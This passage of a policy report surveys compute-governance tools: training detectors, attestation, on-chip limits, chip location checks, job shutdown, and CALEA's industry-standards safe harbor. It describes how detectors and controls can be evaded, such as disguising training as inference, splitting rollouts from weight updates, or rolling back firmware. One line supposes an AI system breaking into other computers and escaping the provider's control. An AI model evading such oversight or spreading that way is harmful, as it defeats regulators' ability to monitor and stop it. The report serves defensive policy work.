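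Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate, using five minutes of readings from a meter that takes just two a second. It still caught 87% of runs within a day against the most effective disguise they tried. In a small test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model.

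However, all of their power readings were simulated, because data centre operators don't share such measurements. They also had to build their own model of what inference looks like. They warn that some ordinary work, including inference in large batches, draws power in a similar rhythm. The detector looks promising, but it needs a trial at a real data centre before anyone writes it into a rule.

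Jiang and colleagues ran such a trial with network traffic, though their purpose was to find out why customers' training jobs were slow. The provider knew which machines each customer had rented but not how the customer had divided them into jobs. Chips working on the same job send data to one another, so the software grouped chips by which ones communicated with each other. It could not observe traffic inside each machine, so it inferred that traffic from the physical layout. From one minute of records, it identified the training jobs with 100% accuracy.

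The platform hosted only training, so the perfect score is not evidence that the method can tell training from inference. It does show that a provider can match chips to individual jobs without looking at their content, which is useful for metering. The method also relied on equipment at the network switches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the links between individual chips as very difficult and warns that taps further out may reveal less.

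### When training consists mostly of inference

Conventional training adjusts a model on a fixed collection of data. Developers increasingly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are called rollouts, and generating them is inference. Rollouts take up most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) adds that developers often generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve the public.

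Training still differs from running a public service, which answers requests as they arrive. A training program starts with a whole batch of tasks and often has to wait for the slowest attempt. The weights also change after each update, so the machines producing rollouts need new copies. A provider might therefore notice little outside traffic and regular transfers of an entire model between machines. The lack of outside traffic alone is weak evidence of training, since a company testing a finished model on thousands of questions would also have little.

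The classification experiments do not settle whether this works, because neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp included reinforcement learning among their categories of ordinary training. The closest test is one of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, which mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier detected at least 87% of the disguises in that round, even when the disguise was new to it.

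But that test mixed both kinds of work on the same chips. A developer can put rollouts on one group of machines and weight updates on another, and a classifier that examines chips one at a time would label most of the job as inference. Short recordings could also miss the weight updates. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update, but a five-second sample of reinforcement learning could easily fall in a long stretch of rollouts and contain none. The published accuracy figures are therefore good evidence about conventional training but little evidence about reinforcement learning. A provider would probably have to follow a job for hours, across all the machines that exchange data, to recognise it as reinforcement learning.

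The mixing also affects what a regulator should count. If 70% of the 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example went on rollouts, a rule that counted only weight updates would record about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting everything avoids disputes over what to include, but the total is still not a good guide to what the model can do. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. The model did far better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after reasoning training that probably took less than 10% as much computing as GPT-4o's original training.

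*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and Ansari notes that existing thresholds apply only to training. A developer might train a smaller model and compensate by letting it compute for longer on each question. A mandate would therefore hold up better if it required providers to be able to total all of a customer's computing, including both training and inference, and used the distinction between them only to decide which customers to question. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar process, in which the customer declares what a large job is for, the provider runs an automatic check, and staff follow up when the result is doubtful.

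### What confidential computing hides

Cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they must to keep the system running or the law compels them. On a conventional machine, customers rely largely on that promise, because the operator controls the hardware and could often read the data. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier by keeping the customer's data encrypted in memory and processing it only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operator cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

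The provider can then no longer inspect the model, its training data or its code, even if a court orders it to. It still knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer has, how long they run and how much electricity they draw. It can also measure how much data moves between machines, but not what the data contains. Identity checks and billing-based metering therefore work as before.

The detailed readings from inside the chip are less certain to be available, because they can leak information about a job and a strict design might switch them off. Without them, the provider would have to assume a utilisation and a number format. In the worked example, it could be certain only that the customer used no more than 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit ones.

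*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection can still slow down data-heavy training substantially, which may limit how many developers use it for large training runs. But a mandate meant to last for decades should not depend on that, and it is safer to require only measurements that a provider can take without reading the customer's data.

Measuring from outside the chip works despite the encryption, but a sufficiently detailed recording can itself expose private information. Gargiulo and Kulp point to research in which attackers recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from physical signals. Readings taken once or twice a second would presumably reveal much less, which is a reason to prescribe the coarsest measurement that is sufficient. For facts that no outside measurement can establish, such as which dataset a developer used, the protected hardware can produce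 an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. A customer could use this to prove a specific claim to the provider or a regulator without handing over the code.

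## Verifying claims about a workload, locating chips and shutting jobs down

A regulator can use identity checks and metering to learn who is computing and roughly how much. To enforce some rules, it might also need to confirm what a developer says about a training run, find out where an accelerator is, or stop a job. Companies already sell some of these functions, while others are still only proposals.

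### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign statements, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres:

1. Software on the server asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration. A measurement is typically a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
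2. The chip signs the measurements with its key.
3. The server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Systems like this normally also send the chip a fresh random number to include in its answer, so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer. Fleet Intelligence repeats the attestation daily or on demand. It offers attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so owners of the older H100 can use only the monitoring.

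A pass means that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with approved firmware and settings. It doesn't show whether the chip is training a chatbot, simulating the weather or sitting idle. To cover the job, the measurements have to include the customer's own program, which confidential computing makes possible. If a regulator had reviewed a training program in advance, a signed hash could show that the customer ran that exact program. The program could also count its own operations or hash the training data, and include the result in the signed statement.

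This is mostly still in the future. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They thought confidential computing might change that with more research.

The hash in an attestation shows that the developer used a certain file, but someone still has to examine the file to know whether it contains, for example, dangerous biology. The attestation also covers only the chips that signed it, so a developer could attest to a harmless run on one cluster and do something else on another. It can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, and an owner with physical access might be able to extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware rather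 than by a secret key. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified up to 100% of chips.

### Checking a declared training run

Another approach is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code, settings and data used between them. A checker picks some intervals at random, reruns the declared training from the copy saved at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The checker has to allow for small differences, because large clusters do arithmetic in a slightly varying order, which changes the rounding.

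The checker does not have to repeat much. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the checker tests *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the intervals are false and 60 are tested, the chance of testing at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 intervals, those 60 would account for 0.6% of the original computing. Storage is a bigger burden. A model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so 10,000 copies would fill 8.1 petabytes, not counting the extra data that the training program needs to resume from each copy.

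Verifying a workload also requires access to its code and data, which developers guard closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using chips that both sides have inspected and secured. These chips could rerun declared work and run safety tests on the declared model without giving the inspectors a copy.

Rerunning a declared job cannot reveal an undeclared one. The same report therefore also proposes devices that log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors that record measurements such as power draw. If a cluster were secretly doing other work, its declared jobs would look unnecessarily slow or its chips would use more power than those jobs needed. Power readings alone could miss a lot of hidden work, as Kimpson and colleagues' figures showed.

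These verification methods were designed for treaties between rival governments, and a domestic regulator could probably use less demanding ones. For example, an independent cloud company can compare the training run a customer declared with that customer's bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms it reviews, so such proof is a poor candidate for a legal requirement today.

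### Limits built into the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the checker into the hardware. Their system, flexHEG, would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this "supervisor" as monitoring every instruction and data transfer. It could count operations, confirm that a job obeys an agreed rule and stop the job if it does not. The system is "flexible" because its rules could change after the chip leaves the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for an open-source design and considers modifications ranging from software changes to custom hardware.

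The simplest limit is an allowance of operations that each chip counts down as it works. To continue after the allowance runs out, the owner needs a new licence signed by whoever controls the scheme. The chip checks the signature without an internet connection. In the earlier example of 16,000 accelerators, each one performs about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations over the 60-day run, so with an allowance of 10²¹, the chips would stop after about 29 days without a new licence.

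This kind of allowance limits the operations each chip can perform, not the total used to train a model. A developer with three times as many chips could finish the same run without a new licence, because each chip would perform only about 0.7 × 10²¹ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore also considers "fixed sets", which restrict the group of chips that can exchange data at high speed.

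The security hardware would take up little space on the chip. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The harder problem is that nobody has built a working prototype. In the flexHEG design, all traffic in and out of the chip passes through the supervising processor, and no one has published measurements of how much that would slow the chip down.

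The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop on-chip metering, plus four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with the four years CALEA gave carriers. Older chips would stay in use with weak guarantees or none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that engineers could retrofit some functions, but not the full system.

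A cheaper option is to use the H100's existing counters for operations and data transfers. But engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. An owner might also remove a limit written in firmware by reinstalling an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so even a firmware limit might need new chips. The counters could help a cooperative cloud company keep better records, but they are not much use against an owner determined to cheat.

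### Locating a chip by network delay

A cloud company knows where its own machines are, so regulators want location checks mainly to catch smuggled chips, which may end up with operators unknown to regulators. GPS works poorly for this because satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, puts the cost of faking them at about $200.

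Measuring network delay is more secure. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or parts of Indonesia and Thailand, but not in mainland China. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes mainland China.

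A quick answer is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because data rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. After experimenting with real network timings, IAPS expected that chips in permitted places would often answer too slowly, perhaps more than half the time. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but disabling the chip automatically would be a serious mistake.

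More landmarks help because the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS expected a basic scheme to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The best recent methods get the typical error below 10 kilometres when landmarks are plentiful. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a more cautious figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but not the building.

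Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals little about its use. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is right, so location checks cannot replace customer checks at a cloud company. They can still help against smuggling, because there the regulator mainly needs to know which country the chip is in.

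*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends using delay checks as a first screen and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because chips must be running to respond. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors alleged that the smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with fake serial-number stickers. Those replicas could not have produced a signed response to a delay check, so each method compensates fairly well for the other's weaknesses.

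### What Nvidia has shipped, and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in 2025 as an opt-in service. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about six times the number used to train Llama 3 405B.

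Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. Still, the announcement weakens the industry's claim that tracking may be impossible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

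The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill's central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported covered chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit at the customer's site. Rehman objects that an operator could move chips before a predictable audit, and that a year is too long to wait.

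The choice of mechanism also determines how closely the bill resembles CALEA. Manufacturers would have to build a capability before anyone asked to use it if Commerce required signed answers to location checks, but they might not have to build anything if it accepted audits.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news on December 3 that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported several chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text of the package was not yet public.

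### Stopping a job

Compute providers can already stop their customers' work. The software that assigns machines to a customer can also take them back, so an employee can suspend the customer's account and shut down everything running under it. If the customer has installed its own operating system, the provider can still disconnect the machines from the network or cut their power. A colocation landlord can switch off a tenant's electricity.

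These methods can stop more than the job that concerns the regulator. Suspending an account may also stop the customer's public service and payroll, and cutting power to a row of machines may affect other customers. To stop only one job, the provider needs an up-to-date record of which machines the job is using. Jiang and colleagues' work at Huawei Cloud suggests that providers can work this out from network traffic, at least on a platform that hosts only training.

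The provider would also have to preserve or lock the saved copies of the model. Otherwise the customer could download the latest copy and resume training elsewhere. For the same reason, an order to one provider might achieve little unless other providers received it too.

If providers had a duty to shut jobs down promptly, like the one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, their on-call staff would also need to know how to confirm that an order was genuine and to have practised the procedure. No provider appears to have published a test of how fast it could stop one large job on request without disrupting other jobs.

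How quickly a provider needs to stop a job depends on the danger. In the 60-day example, the run would complete less than 0.1% of its computing if stopping it took an hour, and about 12% if it took a week. For ordinary training, a deadline of a day would probably be enough. If an AI system is breaking into other computers, an hour could be far too long, because by then it may be running on machines the provider does not control.

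The main argument for caution in shutting jobs down is the risk of mistakes. A training run stopped by mistake loses the work done since the last saved copy, plus the time the machines sit idle. With 16,000 chips and hourly saves, the lost work is at most 16,000 chip-hours, and each idle day wastes another 384,000. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the lost work costs up to $32,000 and each idle day costs $768,000.

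Stopping inference by mistake could be much worse, because it harms people who depend on the service and have no part in the dispute. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. A mistaken order to shut down such a model could have the same effect.

A workload classifier should therefore not shut jobs down automatically. At the error rates in the earlier example, it would stop 49 training runs and 29 jobs that it had mistaken for training runs. It would be safer to have a person decide, and to pause the job while keeping its machines reserved and its data intact. The provider could then undo a mistake within hours.

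A switch inside the chip would go further, because it could stop an owner who runs a private data centre and ignores the order. IAPS mentions chips that stop working, or work more slowly, when nobody can verify their location. Nvidia does not offer this. It told CNBC, in a statement republished by Vietnam Star, that its monitoring software cannot disable chips and that "There is no kill switch".

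A clause in the Chip Security Act bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring kill switches, but manufacturers would still be free to add them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this clause and overstates it by saying the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

### How ready each function is

In the table below, "in use" means companies or governments already perform the function in ordinary business, "demonstrated" means someone has made it work in a test, and "research" means nobody has shown a complete working version. Most functions in use rely on a cooperative provider or chip owner. Most of those meant to work against an owner who controls the hardware and wants to cheat are still research.

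| Function | Readiness | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities | In use | Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced checks on chip buyers as established |
| Metering from billing records | In use | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as currently deployable, using records providers already keep |
| Combining records from several providers | Research | Seferis and Fist argue that it is feasible but describe a proposal |
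| Classifying conventional training from chip sensors | Demonstrated | Rahman and Tajdari tested it on 1,404 jobs |
| Detecting training from a building's power meter | Research | Kimpson and colleagues used simulated readings |
| Attesting to a chip's identity and firmware | In use | Nvidia offers it on its newest chips |
| Proving what data or safety tests a run used | Research | Heim and colleagues say it needs further development |
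| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | Research | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks it among the least mature mechanisms |
| Location reports through the manufacturer's software | In use | Nvidia reports coverage of more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Location checks with independent landmarks | Demonstrated | Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s |
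| Tamper-resistant metering and limits on the chip | Research | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes the lack of working prototypes |
| Full flexHEG system | Research | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls it conceptual |
| Cutting off a customer's access | In use | Heim and colleagues include it among functions feasible with providers' existing techniques |
| Promptly stopping one job and nothing else | Demonstrated in part | Jiang and colleagues matched machines to jobs but did not test shutdown |

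## Industry standards as proof of compliance

A law requiring providers to be able to measure how much computing a customer uses would leave open which machines to count, which peak rate to assume and how to report the result. CALEA left similar gaps in 1994. It described its four required functions too briefly for anyone to build a telephone switch from them. Congress left the details to the telephone industry and gave carriers a strong reason to follow the industry's standards.

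### How section 107 works

Section 107 creates a safe harbor, a rule under which meeting a standard counts as complying with the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier "shall be found to be in compliance" with section 103 if it meets a publicly available standard that an industry association, a standards body or the FCC has adopted for that purpose. Manufacturers get the same protection. The Attorney General must consult the standards bodies, telephone users and state utility commissions, but cannot veto the standards adopted.

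Carriers do not have to follow the standard. The House Judiciary Committee reasoned that Congress could lawfully let private bodies draft it because carriers could meet section 103 in some other way and the FCC could replace the industry's standard. The precedents it cited included a 1908 Supreme Court decision upholding a law that let the American Railway Association set the height of drawbars on freight cars.

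A carrier can launch a new service when no standard exists, but it must still comply with section 103. In a 1998 filing quoted in RCR Wireless' *McCollum Backs Off Some CALEA Changes*, the FBI argued that carriers' core obligations were "in no way dependent" on a safe harbor. That is a fair reading of the statute, but carriers could hardly buy equipment that manufacturers did not yet know how to build.

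If industry produces no standard, or if any person or government agency thinks the standard is deficient, they can petition the FCC to write one. The FCC's version must:

1. meet the requirements of section 103 by cost-effective methods;
2. protect the privacy and security of communications that police have no authority to intercept;
3. minimise the cost to residential telephone customers;
4. serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services;
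5. allow reasonable time and conditions for the change.

These five tests apply to the FCC but not to the industry body that writes the first version of the standard, a difference that later mattered in court.

### The fight over the first draft

The Telecommunications Industry Association began work on a standard in spring 1995. In *Testimony of Thomas E. Wheeler*, Wheeler (1997) told Congress that 40 to 50 representatives of carriers and manufacturers met for at least a week every month and had a draft of more than 170 pages by October. Wheeler, who ran the wireless carriers' trade association and so was not a neutral witness, also said that police representatives came to every meeting but contributed little of technical value in the first year.

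In April 1996 the FBI began circulating its own specification, the Electronic Surveillance Interface. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General dates its formal release to June. The document listed the features the FBI wanted and the format for delivering them. It called for delivery within 500 milliseconds, which Wheeler said was several times faster than some switches reacted to dialled digits. CALEA bars agencies from requiring a specific design, so the FBI could not impose the document and instead submitted it to the industry committee. Engineers had to reconcile it line by line with the industry's text. They adopted many of the FBI's requirements but rejected others they thought went beyond the statute.

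In March 1997 the committee put its draft to a vote as a full national standard, under a procedure that let police agencies and privacy groups vote alongside companies. The FBI sent more than 70 pages of comments and urged police agencies to vote no, which blocked the draft. A revised version failed that autumn. Gregson's *Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold* reported suggestions from industry that the FBI had recruited 186 "no" votes to overwhelm 26 industry votes in favour. An FBI spokesman replied that CALEA affected state and local police too, and that they had a right to a say. They did have that right, but these agencies had mostly stayed out of the drafting, so their votes were a poor measure of the document's technical quality.

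In December 1997 the association published the document anyway, as an interim standard called J-STD-025, or the J-Standard. Within four months the FCC had received petitions to change it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to a function that gave police the location of the antenna handling a mobile call, and to another that could give them the content of packet data when they had only a pen register order. The Justice Department and the FBI asked for nine more functions, which became known as the punch list.

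### The nine functions

The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept both functions that the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed. It required four of the nine punch-list functions in full and two in part, and refused the other three. The FCC based the cost shares below on revenue estimates from five manufacturers.

| Function | What police would receive | Share of punch-list cost | FCC in 1999 | Afterwards |
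|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialled-digit extraction | Every digit the target dials after a call connects | 29% | Required | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| Party hold, join and drop | A message when someone joins, leaves or goes on hold in a conference call | 15% | Required | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| In-band and out-of-band signalling | Notice of tones and messages to the target's phone, such as a busy signal | 14% | Required | Court vacated, FCC restored |
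| Subject-initiated dialling and signalling | Notice that the target has used a feature such as call forwarding | 8% | Required | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| Conference-call content | Conversations on conference calls the target sets up, including those of people on hold | 9% | Required in part | Nobody challenged it |
| Timing information | Time stamps that match call data to the right conversation | 5% | Required in part | Nobody challenged it |
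| Surveillance status | Confirmation that a wiretap is working | – | Refused | Nobody challenged the refusal |
| Continuity tone | A warning that the delivery line has failed | – | Refused | Nobody challenged the refusal |
| Feature status | Notice that the target has added or dropped a service | – | Refused | Nobody challenged the refusal |

If the target left a conference call and the others kept talking through another company's equipment, the target's carrier did not have to supply the rest of the conversation.

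The FCC refused the last three functions because section 103 requires carriers to be "capable of" interception, and it did not think this meant carriers had to prove continually that the capability worked. A compute law could have the same gap. If it said only that a provider must be able to stop a job, the provider might never have to run a drill. If Congress wanted regular testing, it would need to write that into the statute.

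### What the court decided

Telephone associations and civil liberties groups challenged the four functions that the FCC had added in full, as well as antenna location and packet data. On August 15, 2000, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, vacated the four additions and upheld the other two in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

The main dispute was whether the definition of call-identifying information, which covers the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication, was limited to telephone numbers, as the challengers argued. Tatel, writing for the court, found the definition ambiguous. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, the FCC could therefore have chosen any reasonable reading, provided it explained its choice.

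The FCC had treated a call-waiting tone as an "origin" and putting someone on hold as a "temporary" one, without explaining how those words could apply. It had also changed the J-Standard without saying what was wrong with the standard's definitions, which referred only to telephone numbers. Congress had given industry the first chance to draft standards, and the court thought this role would mean little if the FCC could change a standard without first finding it deficient.

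The FCC also handled cost poorly. The manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the core J-Standard and $414 million from the punch list. The FCC had compared the cost of each function with that of the whole standard and found it "not so exorbitant" as to rule the function out. The court noted that the punch list added more than 45 percent to the cost. When it asked whether 90 percent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer answered, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

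The 45 percent figure seems to cover all nine functions, including the three that the FCC had rejected. The four in dispute came to about $277 million, or 30 percent of the core cost. But the objection still applies, because the FCC had no test that would have justified 30 percent either.

The antenna location requirement survived because the FCC had explained its reasoning. The FCC said that CALEA's ban on revealing location under a pen register order alone would be pointless if location could never be call-identifying information. It also reasoned that police could usually work out a landline caller's address from the number, and that the antenna in use at the start and end of a mobile call was a rough equivalent. It rejected a request from New York's police for a way to pinpoint a phone throughout a call. CDT (2009) later accused the FBI of using CALEA to turn wireless phones into tracking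 devices, which overstates what the 1999 requirement did.

Everyone agreed that the address in a packet's header was call-identifying information. Carriers said they could not separate the header from the content, while the FBI said that police equipment could. The FCC did not think it had enough evidence to decide. It asked the Telecommunications Industry Association to study the problem for a year and, in the meantime, allowed carriers to deliver whole packets. The court accepted this as a temporary measure but added that nothing in CALEA let police obtain content without the proper order.

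Apart from the merits of these two functions, the court also reasoned that industry had already put them in its own standard, so the FCC's poor cost analysis did not affect them. The privacy groups had never agreed to that standard. Wheeler's testimony suggests that the location function was a compromise with the police. If so, a function that the companies and the FBI had settled between themselves was exempt from the cost review that applied to the FCC's own additions.

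The FCC restored all four functions in April 2002. According to the Federal Register (2002), it redefined the disputed terms to refer to a "party or place", not just a telephone number. A call could then terminate at a switch, for example, while one party was on hold. The FCC decided that "cost-effective" meant cheaper than other ways of getting the same information, and it found no satisfactory alternatives. It calculated that the four functions would cost at most a one-off $1.45 per wireless subscriber and $1.20 per residential landline customer.

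The carriers had won in court, but by then five manufacturers had put all six required functions into a single software upgrade, so leaving one out might not have saved anything. The carriers had less than three months, until June 30, 2002, to deploy the software they had objected to.

### Digits that are both routing and content

Dialled-digit extraction was the most expensive function on the punch list and the hardest to fit to the two kinds of court order. A target using a calling card dials a toll-free number and, once the call connects, dials the number of the person they want to reach. The second number is routing information, which a pen register order covers. If the target instead calls a bank and keys in an account number, those digits are content. The target's own telephone company cannot tell the two apart because it carries both as tones on an open voice line.

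In 1999 the FCC required carriers to be able to supply all of these digits under a pen register order, although it said it was concerned about bank account numbers. The FCC's lawyer told the court that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court replied that hand-wringing and worrying could not replace reasoned decision-making.

On its second attempt, the FCC considered two alternatives. Police could serve a separate order on the long-distance company, but they would not get the number as the call happened. They could also decode the tones with their own equipment, but they would have to receive the entire conversation to get the digits. The FCC kept the requirement and added one for a switch that lets the carrier turn digit extraction on or off without affecting other functions. It left the courts to decide which orders covered the digits.

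The switch delivers all the digits or none, so it cannot separate digits that are content from those that are not. In *In re Certified Question of Law* (2016), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review found that no available technology could separate them before collection. By then, several federal courts had refused to let criminal investigators collect any of these digits with a pen register order. The review court allowed their collection in a foreign intelligence case, under an order that barred investigators from using any content they picked up.

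Compute providers would also have signals that mix information needed for oversight with information that should stay private, such as detailed power readings that can expose a model's design. But a compute standard could prescribe coarser readings, an option that doesn't exist for telephone numbers.

### What the safe harbor bought, and what it cost

The safe harbor produced a detailed specification without giving the police power to design telephone switches. Most of the specification was uncontroversial, since the petitions disputed only two functions in the J-Standard and nine that it left out. The FCC also did not need a large staff of switch engineers, because after its 1999 ruling it gave the Telecommunications Industry Association seven months to amend the standard. It kept its staff out of the drafting so that it could judge any later dispute impartially.

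The main drawback of relying on industry standards was delay. The J-Standard appeared more than three years after CALEA became law, and the list of functions was not settled until April 2002, seven and a half years after. In 2006 the Inspector General called the lengthy standards process the main reason that carriers had still not finished equipping their landline networks, although some were also waiting for the government to pay. One carrier estimated that the software took another 18 to 24 months to develop after a requirement was agreed.

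Writing the first draft of the standard gave industry leverage. CALEA requires carriers to provide call-identifying information only if it is "reasonably available". The industry's J-Standard defined this as information present at an interception point "for call processing purposes". The FBI objected that carriers could control what was available by choosing where to put the interception points. The FCC dropped the call-processing condition and counted information as available if it was present at an interception point and the carrier could supply it without unduly burdensome changes to its network.

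Correcting that definition took a petition and a long proceeding. The FCC declined to examine any part of the standard that nobody had petitioned about. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups protested that this shielded the rest of the standard from public scrutiny.

Much the same happened with a later standard for wireless data, J-STD-025-B. The FBI withdrew from active work on it in February 2003, complaining that its view counted as only one vote and that the committee had repeatedly rejected its proposals. Some carriers upgraded their systems to meet the standard anyway, because it was the only official one for packet data. The FCC's *Pleading Cycle Extended*, a notice inviting comments, records that the Justice Department eventually petitioned for four additional or modified functions. The FBI told the Inspector General that it would prefer to make industry explain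 why a function was not feasible, instead of having to explain why police needed it.

### Who could write a compute standard

No single standards body covers compute providers the way the Telecommunications Industry Association covered telephone switches. Attestation has the most existing standards to build on. DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers, publishes an attestation protocol called SPDM. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, published a general architecture for remote attestation. Neither document specifies which measurements would show how a customer had used a chip.

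The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models are a useful starting point for metering. They let developers estimate the computation used in a training run from the number of chips and the running time, with the same formula a provider would use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has also published advice on counting training computation. But both are written for developers measuring their own models, and a provider would also need rules about what utilisation and number format to assume.

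The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025. The guidelines cover verifying people, but compute providers have a harder time finding out who controls a company. Another candidate, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company has the right procedures, but the certificate is not evidence that the company can stop a training run within an hour.

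Companies already meter usage from billing records, keep identity records and attest chip firmware, so these practices are probably mature enough to standardise now. Suspending a customer's whole account probably is too. A standard for stopping a single job should wait until providers have tested how quickly they can do it without disrupting other work.

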